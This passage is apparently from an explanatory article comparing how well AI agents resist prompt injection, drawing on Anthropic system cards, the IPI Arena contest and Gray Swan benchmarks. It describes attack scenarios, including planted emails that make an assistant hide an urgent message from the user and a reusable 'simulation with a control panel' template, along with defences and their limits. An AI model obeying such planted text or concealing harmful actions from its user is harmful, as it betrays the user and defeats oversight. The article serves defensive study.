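Anthropic replied that the new attacker was strong and optimised against Claude, and that it worked in simplified scenarios where the model could always discover the injection. It expected lower rates in real use. That is a good reason not to treat 78.6% as an everyday rate, but it does not make the 0% more reliable, because that figure probably came from the same simplified cases. The main change between November and February was the attacker. The published results include no models from other companies, so they do not show whether Opus 4.5 was weaker than its rivals against this kind of attack.

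In February 2026, Shade never broke Opus 4.6 in its coding test, with or without extended thinking. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade had broken the later Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios without extended thinking and in 23 with it. Opus 4.8 had done no worse than Opus 4.6 on the ART benchmark, so the increase more likely came from a better attacker or harder scenarios than from a weaker model.

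In the February computer-use test, safeguards only modestly lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts, from 78.6% to 64.3% for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. They helped much more in Anthropic's own browser test, where an adaptive attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with standard thinking succeeded in 63 scenarios (16.2%) without safeguards and in four (1.03%) with the safeguards Anthropic had released alongside the model. Part of the difference between the two tests may come from the browser attacker having fewer attempts.

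With a later version of the safeguards, attacks succeeded in slightly more scenarios (1.54%), but Anthropic reported 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. False alarms make an agent less useful, so a developer may accept a few more successful attacks to reduce them.

### The IPI Arena competition

Human attackers targeted Opus 4.5 in the IPI Arena competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tool use. In each one, the attacker controlled a single piece of text, such as an email or a code comment.

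In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600. With an average of about 325 attempts per scenario, participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

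The 0.5% also understates how often Opus 4.5 did something harmful. When it took the harmful action, its final reply met the remaining conditions only about 24% of the time, which implies it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. In the other cases the user had a better chance of noticing, but by then the agent might already have deleted a file or sent the data.

One attack template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios in the full set and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 successful attacks based on it.

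The contest supports the November ranking fairly well. The three Claude models finished in the same order as before, with Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and found that most models had faced between 130 and 160 people, so uneven attention probably did not produce the ranking. The contest also addresses the November test's biggest gap, because participants could write new attacks against Opus 4.5 and see how it responded.

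When the researchers reran the contest's winning attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The comparison was slightly unfair to Opus 4.5, because the set included 44 attacks that had already worked on it and none from people targeting Gemini 3 Pro. At least half of those 44 worked again, accounting for about a third of Opus 4.5's failures.

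However, the contest was not fully independent of the November test. Gray Swan organised both, and Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design. Most models in the contest, including Opus 4.5, had thinking turned off, whereas all five had it on in November. That is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst even with thinking on. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, so the contest is weaker evidence about where it ranks.

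### A new benchmark for newer models

By mid-2026, Claude models were doing so well on the ART benchmark that it could barely distinguish between them. In June, Anthropic announced in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that it would stop using the benchmark. Gray Swan's replacement draws on the IPI Arena and contains only indirect attacks. It has 28 new scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan's participants wrote the attacks, and the final set contains 1,130 that transferred well between models.

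The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026, gives these results at k=15, all with extended thinking:

| Model | Attack success rate at k=15 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These numbers can't be compared directly with ART scores because the attacks and scenarios are different, direct attacks are missing, and the attacker gets at most 15 attempts rather than 100. The difference between 63.0% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore doesn't measure progress.

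Each of the 28 scenarios is worth about 3.6 percentage points, so the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is too small to mean much. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about five scenarios. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so the set-up if anything favoured the rivals.

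The new benchmark is still a fixed set, and a model can do well on it and badly elsewhere. In July, Anthropic also reported a new browser test in which professional red-teamers had ten attempts at an attack in each of 129 scenarios. The last column shows auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards.

| Model, with thinking | Scenarios broken without safeguards | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
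|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Mythos 5 scored almost the same as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the red-teamers successfully attacked it in more than half the browser scenarios when it had no safeguards. Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the four Claude models on the benchmark but the best in the browser scenarios.

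Opus 5 also held up well against Shade, but with thinking and no safeguards, Shade still broke it in one of 14 computer-use scenarios and 13 of 40 coding scenarios. The coding attacker had trained on earlier models and had not yet been tuned against Opus 5. An attacker trained on Opus 5 might do considerably better, as the stronger attacker did against Opus 4.5.

Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. On 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced two stronger models. Their system card has a section on prompt injection, and Mowshowitz reviewed the card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection in the company's own testing, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). That test differs from Gray Swan's, so the results can't be ranked against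 each other.

Google's Gemini 4 models are also vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on business tasks, reports successful attacks on current models from every leading developer. PromptArmor, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, calls it the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model withstood earlier benchmarks but not the different attacks in this one.

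### What a low rate means in practice

A low rate can still mean many successful attacks. Opus 5's average for a single attempt on the new benchmark is 0.2%. If a planted text worked at that rate and 100,000 agents read it, about 200 would follow its instructions. But most pages and emails contain no injection, so the number of victims depends as much on how often agents encounter malicious text as on how well they resist it.

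Attackers in tests also have advantages that real ones usually lack. IPI Arena participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection, could see which tools the agent had used, and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this or find it out beforehand. Anthropic also points out that each repeated attempt increases a real attacker's chance of being detected.

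For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The bound does not cover attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, which the contest did not allow. It also does not cover stronger attackers, because Shade's results changed so much when the attacker improved.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Users can't count on noticing the injection afterwards, because a hijacked agent may give a normal-looking reply, and the full record of its actions is often too long to check.

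### Defences outside the model

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injections is not enough, and call for systems that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. The argument is that training only makes a model more likely to resist an injection, but an agent can't take an action it has no permission for. Without access to a payment tool, for example, it can't make a payment, however persuasive the injection.

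A system that separates untrusted text decides the steps of a task from the user's request before the agent reads anything written by strangers. An email can then affect the wording of a draft reply, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to someone else.

Both measures have drawbacks. Many useful tasks, such as fixing a bug that a stranger has reported, depend on the agent deciding what to do next from what it has just read. Permissions also help less when the harmful action is the same kind of action the task requires. The IPI Arena's designers chose such actions deliberately. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and the attacker needed only that permission to hide the deadline. Separation has a similar weakness, since a planted text could still put a false account number into a payment the user requested.

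Auto mode is a compromise that leaves the agent more freedom. It scans incoming material, as Anthropic's earlier safeguards did, and adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers to succeed. In the July browser test, auto mode made more difference than the choice of model. It cut the number of broken scenarios from 71 to none for Mythos 5 and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8.

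That result is impressive, but no successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%. It is also unclear whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode itself. Scanning incoming material without checking tool calls helped less in some settings. In the computer-use test, Shade's attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking off succeeded in nine of 14 scenarios, whether or not the scanner was on.

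In a public trial in 2026, people sent more than 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret, and none succeeded. At the 0.5% attack success rate that Opus 4.5 had in the IPI Arena, about 30 would have worked. The trial is good evidence that a stranger with an email address can't easily break such an assistant. But it tested only one assistant and one goal, and even in the IPI Arena, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios. A company whose agent handles thousands of different tasks has to worry about the scenarios in which the model is weak, and it may not know which ones those are.
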